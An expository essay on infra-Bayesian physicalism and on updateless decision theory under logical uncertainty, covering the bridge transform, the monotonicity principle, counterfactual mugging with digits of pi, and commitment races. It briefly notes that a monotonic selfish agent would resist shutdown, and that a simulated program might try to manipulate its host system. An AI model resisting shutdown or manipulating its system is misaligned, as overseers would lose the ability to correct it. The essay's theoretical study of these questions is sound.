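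Φ is a set of physical states, each of which can cover the whole history of the universe. Different hypotheses can have different sets Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. A hypothesis is a belief Θ over Γ×Φ, the set of pairs (y, x) where y is a table of outputs and x is a physical state. Θ must contain at least one contribution with a total weight of 1.

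For example, the hypothesis that a reliable calculator is displaying the digit's parity allows an odd digit with an "odd" display and an even digit with an "even" display, but not the two mismatched pairs. It need not specify how likely each parity is. The agent's ordinary, single-number credences form a prior over hypotheses.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel use a hypothesis to work out which programs the physical world is running. Their basic idea is that the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

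To make this exact, they add a third component, α, the set of tables that the physical world leaves open. A program counts as running if every table in α gives it the same output. An intermediate case arises when the physical world depends only on whether the two parity programs agree. In that case, α contains the two tables in which they match, so neither program counts as running on its own, but the physical world does determine that they agree.

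The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

1. Consistency: y is in α for every triple with positive weight.
2. Substitution: take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace y by s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x alone. Discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, then drop α from the rest. The resulting contribution over pairs must belong to Θ.

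In symbols, with elΓ for the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is in α,

$$\operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta\ \text{ for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

Here supp θ is the set of triples with positive weight, (s×id)\* makes the replacement, χ discards the inconsistent triples and pr drops α. Under the substitution condition, if the physical world does not determine an output, the agent's hypothesis must allow that output to change while the physical state stays the same.

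Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical states, a and b. Each hypothesis below contains every contribution that puts weight only on its listed pairs. If the triple (0, {0,1}, a) can have weight, the program need not be running, because the triple's α, {0,1}, allows both outputs.

| Pairs in the hypothesis | Substituting output 1 in (0, {0,1}, a) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
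| (0, a) and (1, b) | gives (1, a), which is not in the hypothesis | the program is running |
| (0, a) and (1, a) | gives (1, a), which is in the hypothesis | the program need not be running |
| (0, a) only | gives (1, a), which is not in the hypothesis | the program is running |

With (0, a) and (1, b), one can infer the output from the physical state, so the conclusion is as expected. With (0, a) and (1, a), the state is the same whatever the output. The transform then also includes the triple (0, {0}, a), on which the program runs, so the agent can't conclude that the program isn't running.

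A program can also run with some probability. Suppose it has two possible outputs, the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which is correct, and each leads to one distribution over physical states. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability of the program not running is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The calculator that was right four times out of five displays "odd" with probability 0.8 if the digit is odd and 0.2 if it is even. The distance is 0.6, so the probability that nothing computed the digit is at most 0.4. A calculator that computes the digit 60% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise would show the same probabilities.

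### Why one distribution isn't enough

The strangest result in the table is that the program counts as running under the hypothesis with only (0, a), even though the physical state is always a and nothing seems to depend on the program. This happens because the agent is already certain of the output and can't compare the world with one in which the output is 1. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running "2+2", to which the answer is always yes.

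A Bayesian agent can't avoid this by being unsure of the output. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to each of the pairs (0, a) and (1, a). If the program weren't running, one could substitute output 0 everywhere, which would put weight 1 on (0, a). But the agent's distribution gives that pair only 0.5, so the substitution condition fails. The set-valued hypothesis with the same two pairs meets the condition because it contains every way of dividing the weight between them, including putting all of it on (0, a).

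The argument works for any single distribution and any number of programs. All the programs run in every contribution to the transform that has a total weight of 1. In some contributions with a smaller total weight, not all of them run, so the claim that they all run is only roughly true. This is what Kosoy means when she says the transform degenerates on ordinary Bayesian hypotheses.

Suppositions also fail when an agent is certain about its own behaviour. If it is certain that its program will output 0 and then supposes that the program outputs 1, no weight remains, so the action it was sure it wouldn't take has an expected loss of zero, the best possible value. The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour to compare its options sensibly.

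These results cast doubt on whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. If an agent starts with (0, a) and (1, a) and then proves that the output is 0, only (0, a) remains, so a program that might have been idle now counts as running. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent's knowledge is itself a physical fact, so once the agent has done the proof, its own state depends on the output. This is a good answer when the agent has worked out the output, but a weaker one when the designer simply wrote an output into the hypothesis, perhaps the wrong one, because the program would still count as running although nothing had calculated its output. Kosoy and Appel leave a formal treatment of the question open.

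### Finding the agent and choosing a policy

Let G be the agent's own program, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts seeing a red room, the agent asks whether the physical world runs G on the input "red room". It does if the world would be different depending on whether G, given that input, raised its left or its right hand. This test replaces the bridge rules. The agent can also give more credence to a theory, such as evolution, because it explains why G is running at all. AIXI takes its own existence for granted and can't reason this way.

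The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy points out that two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an agent, but a single computer that performs every step twice to catch errors is hard to classify. She sees no principled way to separate one copy from two.

To evaluate a policy π, the agent applies the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses, drops the physical states and averages the results using its prior. (Averaging first could hide a running program. If one hypothesis pairs output 0 with state a and output 1 with state b, and another does the reverse, the program runs on both, but in a mixture of the two the state no longer reveals the output.) The agent then supposes that G follows π and finds the worst expected loss:

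$$L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

The maximum is over the contributions in which G follows π. The loss depends on which computations are running and what they output, but not directly on the physical state. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips therefore wants the world to run computations that describe paperclips, and it doesn't distinguish a paperclip from a sufficiently faithful simulation of one. Kosoy accepts this consequence, but not everyone will.

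G has to follow π only on genuine histories, in which the world also ran G at every earlier stage and the agent's computer reported correct outputs. Otherwise the agent would have to consider that somebody might have started it with false memories, and it couldn't learn from anything it remembered. UDT1's policy had no such exception. Kosoy and Appel regard the restriction to genuine histories as a tentative part of the definition.

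### Learning mathematics before acting

Separate axes allow the agent to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when it learns. Physics contains traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. If a button might destroy the agent, the agent can't safely press it to find out. Mathematics seems safer to explore, because the agent can run a program, look at the output and try another. Kosoy argues that an agent with enough computing power can therefore learn computable mathematics, as long as it can ignore the side effects of its calculations.

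The agent can then rely on a prior over physics. Finding the best policy under that prior is a mathematical problem, so an agent that learns enough mathematics comes close to the plan an ideal Bayesian would make from the same prior. It still doesn't know what the button does, but it knows whether pressing the button is worthwhile in expectation under that prior.

Kosoy's design for such an agent has three modules:

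- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever programs it receives, including rough simulations of possible plans, and returns the results.
- The Learner chooses which programs to run. At the end of training, it produces a program for the Controller.
- The Controller runs that program during deployment. It is the only module that receives observations from outside and acts on the world.

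Kosoy also gives a criterion for the Learner's success. As the computing time available for training grows, the agent's average loss should approach the lowest that any final policy could have achieved, whichever of its hypotheses about mathematics is true. The speed may depend on how complicated the hypothesis is and how hard it is to test. Kosoy does not prove that any algorithm meets this criterion.

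Running a program is also a physical event, so the contrast between safe mathematics and dangerous physics depends on the Simulator. The agent's loss function might count a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person as bad, but the criterion doesn't account for this during training. A program inside the Simulator might also try to manipulate the rest of the system. Kosoy thinks this is unlikely because nothing in training has access to outside observations, but that doesn't rule it out. The method also assumes that the Simulator reports its results correctly.

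### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy has called the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to the theory. Under this principle, the world running more computations can never increase a physicalist agent's loss.

The principle follows from the hypothesis with (0, a) and (1, a), where the agent couldn't rule out that the program was running. Suppose the program simulates a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. In a world whose state depends on the program, the loss is 10. In a world whose state doesn't, the transform still contains a contribution in which the program runs, so the worst case is also 10, and the agent sees no benefit in preventing the simulation. If the agent wanted the program to run and reversed the losses, the worst case would be 0 in the first world and 10 in the second, so it would clearly prefer the first.

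Kosoy and Appel built the transform so that the agent never concludes that a program isn't running, because they wanted its conclusions to become more definite as its description of the world improves, without ever reversing. A hypothesis may describe the world coarsely and leave out computations that a finer description can reveal. For example, a description in terms of tennis balls might omit a calculation going on among the atoms.

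Oddly, the agent must then always rank the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and adding a world with no causal connection to ours can never make things worse, however much misery that world contains. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies are never harmful. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, only the best-off copy counts. This also makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown.

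Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to see their own minds as an ordinary part of the universe. A theory of human values would then need some other kind of agent.
- Something may be wrong with the formalism.
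- No agent can be sure that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to torture may simply give some credence to an afterlife that isn't the worst possible one.
- One could accept the principle and its consequences.

They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then an earlier decision has probably gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, although it would usually have no reason to. They mention one exception, an AI that compromises between several people by giving each a separate world, since Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. This reply seems too optimistic, because an agent that is indifferent to whether it creates suffering could create it as a by-product of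 something else.

### Ogren's non-monotonic version

In 2025, Ogren published a revision, based on Kosoy's mathematics, that removes the principle. It replaces the original "liberal" bridge transform with a "conservative" one, on which a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with the original transform and keep only the maximal contributions, in which no weight could move to a larger α. These have as few programs running as the hypothesis permits.
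2. Apply every substitution s to them, discarding inconsistent triples as before.
3. Add all weighted averages and limits of the results, and then every smaller contribution.

For the hypothesis with (0, a) and (1, a), the conservative transform keeps only triples in which α is {0,1}, so the agent concludes that the program isn't running. The expected loss from the simulated agony falls from 10 to 0, and the agent now has a reason to prevent it. The conclusions for the other two hypotheses in the table stay the same.

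Ogren also states directly which beliefs an agent may hold about tables and running programs. The table y must always be in α, and every contribution must stay within the belief after any substitution. An agent therefore can't be certain of a program's output unless that program is running. Likewise, if one program runs only when another outputs 0, the world must at least partly run that other program too. Ogren proves that the conservative transform produces every belief that meets these conditions, and that mixtures and intersections of such beliefs also meet them. The original transform could produce only the beliefs according to which every program might be running.

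The revision gives up the guarantee that Kosoy and Appel wanted to protect. When an agent whose hypothesis contains (0, a) and (1, a) proves that the output is 0, the hypothesis narrows to (0, a). Under the conservative transform, the agent goes from being sure that the program isn't running to being sure that it is. Learning more has introduced a possibility that the agent had ruled out, whereas the original transform included that possibility from the start.

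Kosoy thinks a weaker form of monotonicity still applies to what an agent can learn. An agent can discover that a program is running, but it can't become confident from evidence that one isn't, because the computation might be hidden in details it hasn't examined. The conservative transform lets an agent care about preventing suffering by having it assume that no such hidden computation exists. Observation can't confirm this assumption, but it seems a sensible default, and most people make it too.

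### What remains unproved

The largest gap is in learning theory. A regret bound limits how much worse a learner does than an agent that already knew the true hypothesis. In 2022, Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel hadn't proved any loss bounds for physicalist agents, though she expected simple ones to hold. For instance, if an experiment with little loss would reveal which hypothesis is true, the agent should do about as well as if it had already known. Ogren's 2025 revision still lists finding a suitable definition of physicalist regret and proving bounds for it as the most important remaining work. Without these, it is hard to check whether the rule about genuine histories is the right one.

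Later results cover agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies regret when an agent makes repeated decisions with such hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* considers a learner that chooses repeatedly among options and has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements planning with such hypotheses in a finite setting. These papers support using sets in place of single distributions, but physicalism still needs similar guarantees for an agent that also has to work out which programs its world is running.

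The bridge transform could still change. Ogren suggests looking for a list of natural requirements that only one transform satisfies, which would settle the choice between the liberal version, the conservative one and any others. Nobody has yet identified a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, and it is unclear how much computation the transform takes. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to real physics but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Several of the paper's proofs rely on monotonicity, so they would need new arguments under Ogren's version.

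## Decisions that come out differently for logical and factual uncertainty

For most bets, it doesn't matter whether an agent's uncertainty is logical or factual. The exceptions are mostly problems where the agent has a reason to care about situations other than the one it is in.

### The doomsday device

Scott Garrabrant imagines a machine that either destroys the Earth or does nothing, depending on a coin toss. One version could destroy the Earth if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. Another could fire a photon at a half-silvered mirror, which reflects it half the time, and destroy the Earth if it bounces back. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the photon bounces back in some branches of the universe and passes through the mirror in others. The uncertainty is then indexical, because an observer doesn't know which branch he is in. The digit, however, is the same in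 every branch. Garrabrant prefers the photon, which leaves the Earth intact in half of the branches, while the digit puts all of them at risk.

The difference seems to be one of value, since the credence is 0.5 either way. Let v(f) be the value of the Earth surviving in a fraction f of the branches. The photon gives v(½) for certain, and the digit gives an even chance of v(1) or v(0). If v(f) = f, both are worth 0.5. If v(f) = √f, the photon is worth about 0.71 and the digit still 0.5. Garrabrant says that losing every branch is much more than twice as bad as losing half of them, which amounts to choosing a v like √f. If the machine only broke a window, most people probably wouldn't care which version they got.

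The example also contrasts logical uncertainty with indexical uncertainty, not with factual uncertainty in general. If there is only one universe, an ordinary coin toss puts the whole universe at risk, just as the digit does.

### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai used counterfactual mugging to illustrate UDT1. In Vladimir Nesov's original version, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the sides of the coin are the other way round: Omega asks for $100 after tails, and after heads it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Its predictions are always right, and it never lies. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

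$$\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, however, the agent can only lose $100 by paying.

If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused to pay. Nesov excludes this by having the agent first hear of the game after the toss. He also stipulates that the offer will never be repeated and that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of the universe. Paying therefore benefits only a version of the agent that doesn't exist, whereas if the coin were like Garrabrant's photon, paying might make the agent's copies in other branches rich.

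One objection in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* is that there could just as easily be a "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. Suppose that before meeting either, an agent gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying is then the better policy if 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, or p is below about a third, so the case for paying depends on the prior. Defenders reply that an agent in Nesov's problem has good evidence of Omega and none of No-mega, but an updateless agent must use this reply carefully, because it's supposed to judge its policy from the prior.

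A symmetrical version makes a stronger case for caring about the other result. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays gets $9,900 for certain. An agent that conditions on the toss sees that paying can't affect its reward for the actual result, so it refuses and gets nothing. It does worse whichever way the coin lands, even if it can legitimately prefer the world it believes it is in.

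### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

A logical coin is a hard-to-compute logical fact used in place of a coin toss. Later in 2009, Nesov used one in a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega announces that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100 for an even digit.

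An agent that can't calculate the digit may give each parity a credence of 0.5 and arrive at 4,950 again. But suppose the agent has calculated that the digit is even. In the coin case, an updateless agent pays after tails because its prior still gives 0.5 to worlds in which the coin landed heads. A prior over possible worlds gives no weight to an odd digit, because no possible world has one in that place, and the reasoner that works out what those worlds contain is also certain of the digit. Paying is therefore worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, even from the prior, so an agent that is completely updateless about coins can still refuse.

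It is also less clear what Omega has to predict. With the coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails". If the digit is odd, Omega needs to know what the agent would do if it were even, but an agent that calculates the digit will find that it is odd. Nesov suggests that Omega find the part of the agent's program that calculates the parity, replace its result with the opposite one and run the rest.

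Critics replied that the surgery has no unique result. A program might calculate the parity in several places or in code that nobody can read, and then the prediction would depend on where Omega cuts. It is harder still to say what someone would do if 1 were even. Slepnev suggested comparing proofs instead. If, assuming "the digit is even", Omega can find a much shorter proof of "the agent pays" than of "the agent refuses", it should treat the agent as one that pays. But if "the digit is odd" has a short proof, then any conclusion has a short proof from "the digit is even".

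### A weak agent and its stronger successor

The refusal causes a conflict between an agent and the agents it might build. Vladimir Slepnev raised this in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI has to write a program P that will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI gets P's winnings. It can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to.
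2. Omega asks P for money only if the digit has the losing parity, so the AI has just one thing to settle, which is whether P pays when asked.
3. Making P pay is equivalent to taking a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other.
4. An AI that gives each parity 0.5 will take this bet. It will therefore write a program that pays, even though the digit will be as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4.
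5. If a good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to doing, the AI should also pay if it gains the power to calculate the digit itself.

One critic objected that when Omega asks P for money, the request shows that the winning side doesn't exist, so the right instruction is to refuse. Slepnev briefly accepted this, but he seems right to have changed his mind, since the AI has to choose before it can know whether Omega will ask. The fifth step is easier to resist, because it requires the agent to keep a bargain it never made with a version of itself that couldn't have existed.

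In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev described an attempt, made mainly with Paul Christiano, to develop a theory under which an agent pays in the mugging but still calculates the digit when someone offers a straightforward bet on it. The agent would need to inherit a "logical prior" over theories that might be inconsistent from creators who couldn't do the calculation.

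The first attempt was to build theories by adding one axiom at a time and rejecting any theory with a short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because an axiom and its negation may each lead to a short proof of a contradiction. The next attempt was to score each theory by how many consistency checks it passes, and to say that A would imply B if adding B to A does not lower A's score. But arithmetic is compatible with both the claim that it is consistent and the claim that it isn't, so this method makes arithmetic imply both.

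The third attempt draws valid proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely. Some start from arithmetic plus the statement "the billionth digit of pi is even", and others from arithmetic plus the statement that it is odd. One of these theories is inconsistent, but few short proofs will reveal it. To evaluate a program, the agent samples proofs that begin with "the agent runs this program" and end with a statement about its payoff. The probability of a given payoff is the share of these proofs that end in it.

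The agent uses these probabilities to choose a program to run, rather than choosing an answer directly. For a straight bet, "calculate the digit and bet accordingly" does well in both theories, so the agent calculates. For the mugging, "pay when asked" does better on average. Slepnev called this UDT1.5. It needs a suitable prior over theories, and he left open how to choose one.

### The paperclip and staple bargain

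Wei Dai had found a version of the problem with two agents. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and sets up the universe accordingly:

| Millionth digit | Omega gives control to | It could make | Or, for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
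| Even | The staple maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

The paperclip maximiser has checked that the digit is odd. The staple maximiser then asks for control of the universe. It argues that both would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. The swap would have given the paperclip maximiser an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of 10¹⁰.

One commenter argued that two agents should coordinate using everything they both know. Since both know the digit, he reasoned, the staple maximiser has nothing to offer, and the paperclip maximiser should keep the whole universe. Wei Dai asked what the paperclip maximiser would do if Omega had explained the game before it could calculate the digit, and let it rewrite itself. It would surely have turned itself into an agent that hands over control. The commenter then changed his mind more than once. He was bothered that learning the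 digit makes the agents worse off on average, whichever parity they find, because it removes their incentive to swap.

Others thought the paperclip maximiser should hand over control for a factual reason. If the universe is large enough, similar games are taking place elsewhere, and in about half of them the roles are reversed. An agent that gives up control here can expect similar agents to give it up in those games, which produces actual paperclips. This is a good reason to cooperate if those games exist, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's question for a universe with only one game.

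Wei Dai compared the bargain to one between two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could fix now how much weight the AI gives to each person's wishes, or have the AI work out a fair compromise later, once it knows how capable it is and what resources each set of wishes would take. If they wait, one of them may turn out to have almost no bargaining power, but if they fix the weights now, they may later see that they chose badly. Wei Dai also asked how far to take the staple maximiser's reasoning, since one could equally ask what deal the agents would have made before they knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

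### Slepnev's proof-length model

Slepnev later worked out the mugging for an agent that reasons only by proof, in the discussion of Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). The agent can find short proofs. The predictor can find medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof can settle the logical coin. The payoffs are:

- If the coin is true and the agent pays, it loses 100.
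- If the coin is false and the predictor finds a medium proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays", the agent receives 10,000.
- Otherwise, it gets 0.

For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of the payoffs it would get if the coin is true and if the coin is false. It adds the two payoffs and takes the action with the highest total. There is a short proof that paying totals −100 + 10,000 = 9,900, because it takes only a short argument to show that the predictor can simulate the agent.

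Refusing would be better if the predictor rewarded the agent anyway, for a total of 10,000. To do so, the predictor would need a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the coin is true. If the agent refuses, the predictor can prove the refusal by simulating the agent. Together, the two proofs would form a medium-length proof that the coin is false. By assumption, no medium-length proof settles the coin, so the predictor can't reward an agent that refuses, and the agent pays.

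Slepnev pointed out a serious gap in this apparent success for updatelessness. The argument relies on the coin being hard, which the designer knows and the agent doesn't. As far as the agent can tell, there may be a medium-length proof that the coin is false, in which case the predictor would reward every agent, including those that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that no such proof exists. Since a contradiction proves everything, it would also have to show that arithmetic has no contradiction of medium length, and it can't do that with short proofs. The agent therefore never finds out what it would get by refusing, and it pays because paying is the only option whose total it knows.

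Slepnev concluded that an agent too weak to compute a logical coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to compute. Demski replied that an agent with credences could still guess this, from experience with similar problems or from the assumptions cryptographers rely on. If the agent couldn't guess that the coin was hard, it would be right to allow that the predictor might have computed it. This seems a fair answer, although it replaces a proof with a judgement that may be wrong.

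### What an agent should refuse to update on

An agent could condition on all information, none, or only some kinds. In a discussion of Martín Soto's work on updatelessness, one participant thought it natural to update on computations but not on observations. This fits well with a world model that contains only possible worlds. The table compares the options for an agent that knows the coin landed tails in the first case and can calculate the digit in the others.

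| What the agent does | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a digit | Straight bet on a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on everything | Refuses | Refuses | Calculates, then bets |
| Updates on computations only | Pays | Refuses | Calculates, then bets |
| Updates on neither and chooses an action | Pays | Pays | Bets without calculating |
| Updates on neither and chooses a program | Pays | Pays | Calculates, then bets |

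The last row has the best results by the standard of the agent's earlier self. Slepnev thinks an agent that cares about consistency must adopt it, because if someone offers today to rewrite the agent so that it pays tomorrow, accepting maximizes its ordinary expected utility. The participant who preferred the second row admitted that it loses some value, but accepted the loss. An agent that follows the second row can also sign a contract when it expects a logical mugging.

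Demski divides the cases by who benefits. In "all-upside" cases, the chooser itself is better off for not using a computation. For example, suppose an agent can simulate its predictor, which has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. An open box holds a thousand dollars. If the agent works out what the predictor did, it will take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can foresee this, so the closed box is empty. If the agent settles on one box without simulating anything, it gets the million. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the chooser loses $100 and only another possible self gains.

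Demski suggested that an agent might handle all-upside cases perfectly by one method and mixed-upside cases less reliably by another. Whether a mixed-upside policy is good depends entirely on the prior, and with logical uncertainty it isn't clear what the prior is. He later said he still found the distinction useful, but it hadn't led to any significant results.

### How long to think before fixing a policy

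An updateless agent has to think before it fixes its policy, or it won't understand the problem. But if it thinks for too long, it will work out the result of the logical coin and refuse to pay. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks how many primality tests an agent should apply if the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime.

Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100 if a certain odd 1,024-bit number is composite, and pays it $10,000 if the number is prime and Omega predicts that the agent would have paid had it been composite. Committing to pay is worthwhile if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 101. An agent that knows only the size of the number puts the chance at 1 in 355, so it commits to refusing. If it first checks for small factors and finds that no prime up to 47 divides the number, the chance rises to about 1 in 98, and it commits to paying. If it then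 runs the Miller–Rabin test before committing, it will probably discover that the number is composite and refuse. The problem does not determine how much the agent should compute before it commits.

Slepnev proposed that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program, and then run it. In principle, this gives the right answer both in the mugging and for a straight bet. Demski objected that the agent's beliefs after such a short time could be very poor, and that it would be stuck with whatever program it had chosen.

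It also matters who picks the logical coin. Suppose Omega rolls a die, adds 761 to the result and looks up that decimal place of pi. The procedure seems random, but the digit is always odd because the 762nd to 767th decimal places are all 9. An agent that gives each parity a probability of 0.5 would lose $100 every time Omega asked for money on "odd". Soto's remedy is to have the agent name a random number before it knows what the game is, and to let that number determine the digit. Demski and others discussed whether an agent that can't do this should use its own early beliefs or try to model how Omega chose the statement. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods, the agent shouldn't pay, however plausible they look.

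### Garrabrant's obstacles

Logical inductors assign credences that behave like prices in a market of simulated traders. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes problems particular to agents that use these credences to choose actions.

The first obstacle is that an agent never sees what would have followed from an action it didn't take. Suppose it can take either 5 or 10 dollars. A trader that starts with most of the market's wealth can bet that taking the 10 would lead to a payoff of 0, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the 5. Because of the bet, the agent expects more from the 5 and takes it. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next time.

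The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action at random now and then. This risks a disastrous action, and it also misleads the agent when others are predicting what it will do. Suppose the agent gets a large bonus if a predictor with the same beliefs expects it to take the 5. The predictor can't foresee the random trials, so in those trials the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent takes. The agent learns that the 10 is always worth 5 dollars more, ends up almost always taking it, and loses the bonus.

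The second obstacle is closer to counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1, and a very powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus, say 100 dollars, provided the predictor thinks it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1, which is worth 5 dollars in the first case and 110 in the second, or 57.50 on average. But when the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, so the agent takes the 10. When the bit is 1, it has no control over what it would have done on 0, so it takes the 10 again and gets only 10 dollars in either case. Garrabrant notes that people face the same problem when they keep secrets. Someone who refuses to comment only when he has something to hide reveals that he is hiding something, so he also has to refuse when he has nothing to hide, even though refusing has social drawbacks.

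A Bayesian agent can solve this by choosing the policy that is best according to its prior, which already contains a credence for everything it might later learn. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its later credences aren't its early ones conditioned on proofs, because its traders have been learning in the meantime. Garrabrant concluded that nobody knew how to combine updatelessness with this kind of logical uncertainty. This is a weakness in the view that logical uncertainty should have its own update rule, at least for agents whose decisions others try to predict.

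### Racing to commit

Counterfactual mugging may never happen to anyone, but bargaining can create similar incentives. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents could do badly against each other. He uses the game of chicken, in which each player can be aggressive or yield. With some illustrative payoffs:

| | Other yields | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
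| Agent yields | 5 | 2 |
| Agent is aggressive | 10 | −50 |

If an agent waits to see what the other does, it can always avoid the −50. But an opponent that knows this will commit to aggression, and the agent will get 2. So the agent has a motive to commit first, before it learns anything about its opponent. If it starts with a credence of 0.95 that the other will yield, aggression has an expected value of 7 and yielding has one of 4.85. Two such agents will both commit and get −50 each.

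An agent can learn too much here without observing anything. If it thinks carefully about the game, it may work out what the other player will do, and then it can no longer ignore the answer. A hasty agent may therefore stop thinking and commit based on its first impressions. An agent also can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, since that decision would depend on what it had learned. Kosoy's argument that mathematics is safe to explore doesn't cover this case, because the danger comes from knowing the result of a calculation, even if running it has no side effects.

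An agent can commit to ignoring some facts but not others. With three facts in question, it can choose among eight sets of facts to ignore, from none of them to all three. But it has to choose without examining the facts too closely, and it may not have thought of some of them at all.

Soto thinks it less likely than not that superintelligent agents would easily coordinate to avoid such races. Their opponents would be as sophisticated as they are, so the problem would get harder as they became more capable. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees and expects such agents to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto also reports unpublished results indicating that updateless policies can be learned fairly well, as long as there isn't too much information that is harmful to have.

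Updating on computations but not on observations would remove an agent's motive to stop thinking, and the rule's defender in the discussion doubted that bargaining gives any good reason to do otherwise. Soto replied that one may not always be able to tell computations from observations, an objection that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. He also thought that other agents might not follow the same rule and could then exploit those that did. The risk of exploitation is a drawback of the rule, but without the rule an agent has a reason to remain ignorant, which seems worse when its first impressions are poor.

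### Choice or commitment

Some philosophers think these disputes confuse two questions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes the name "commitment theory" for theories like UDT. On this view, they are about what an agent should commit to in advance, while ordinary decision theory is about what it should do when it has to act, so the two don't compete. An agent that has calculated the digit could agree that it should have committed to paying, but still refuse because it never made that commitment.

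Demski has recently argued against this reconciliation. He thinks a decision problem should specify what happens to any decision procedure put into it, and that we should judge a procedure by its average result. By that standard, paying in Nesov's original problem is correct. He also thinks something is a single agent because its many decisions serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other.

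He accepts that updateless theories have a drawback, which is that they need a prior the problem doesn't supply. He thinks one of the main open questions is which mathematical truths that prior should include. He also allows that an agent might reasonably refuse to pay if it cares specifically about the real world, whichever that is. For such an agent, the coin toss partly reveals what it values. Refusing would then be a matter of preference, much like choosing the photon over the digit in the doomsday device.

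### Counterfactual Calculation

In the mugging with a digit, the agent learned the logical fact by its own calculation or from an Omega that never lies. Nesov's "Counterfactual Calculation" uses a less reliable source. The agent takes a test on whether Q, a formula too complicated for it to work out, is even. It has no reason to favour either answer, so it uses an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and errs at random. The calculator displays "even", and the agent writes "even" on the test.

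Omega then asks the agent to decide what Omega writes on the test sheet in the situation where the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula. "Even" seems the obvious answer, because the agent is 99% sure that Q is even and Q is the same number in both situations.

From the prior, there are four cases:

| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
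| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The answer is right with probability 0.99 if each sheet matches its own display, but with probability 0.5 if the agent puts "even" on both sheets, because that answer is right only when Q is even. An updateless agent therefore has Omega write "odd". As Nesov said of UDT, the agent uses the display only to find out which situation it is in. An agent that had proved that Q is even would write "even" on both sheets.

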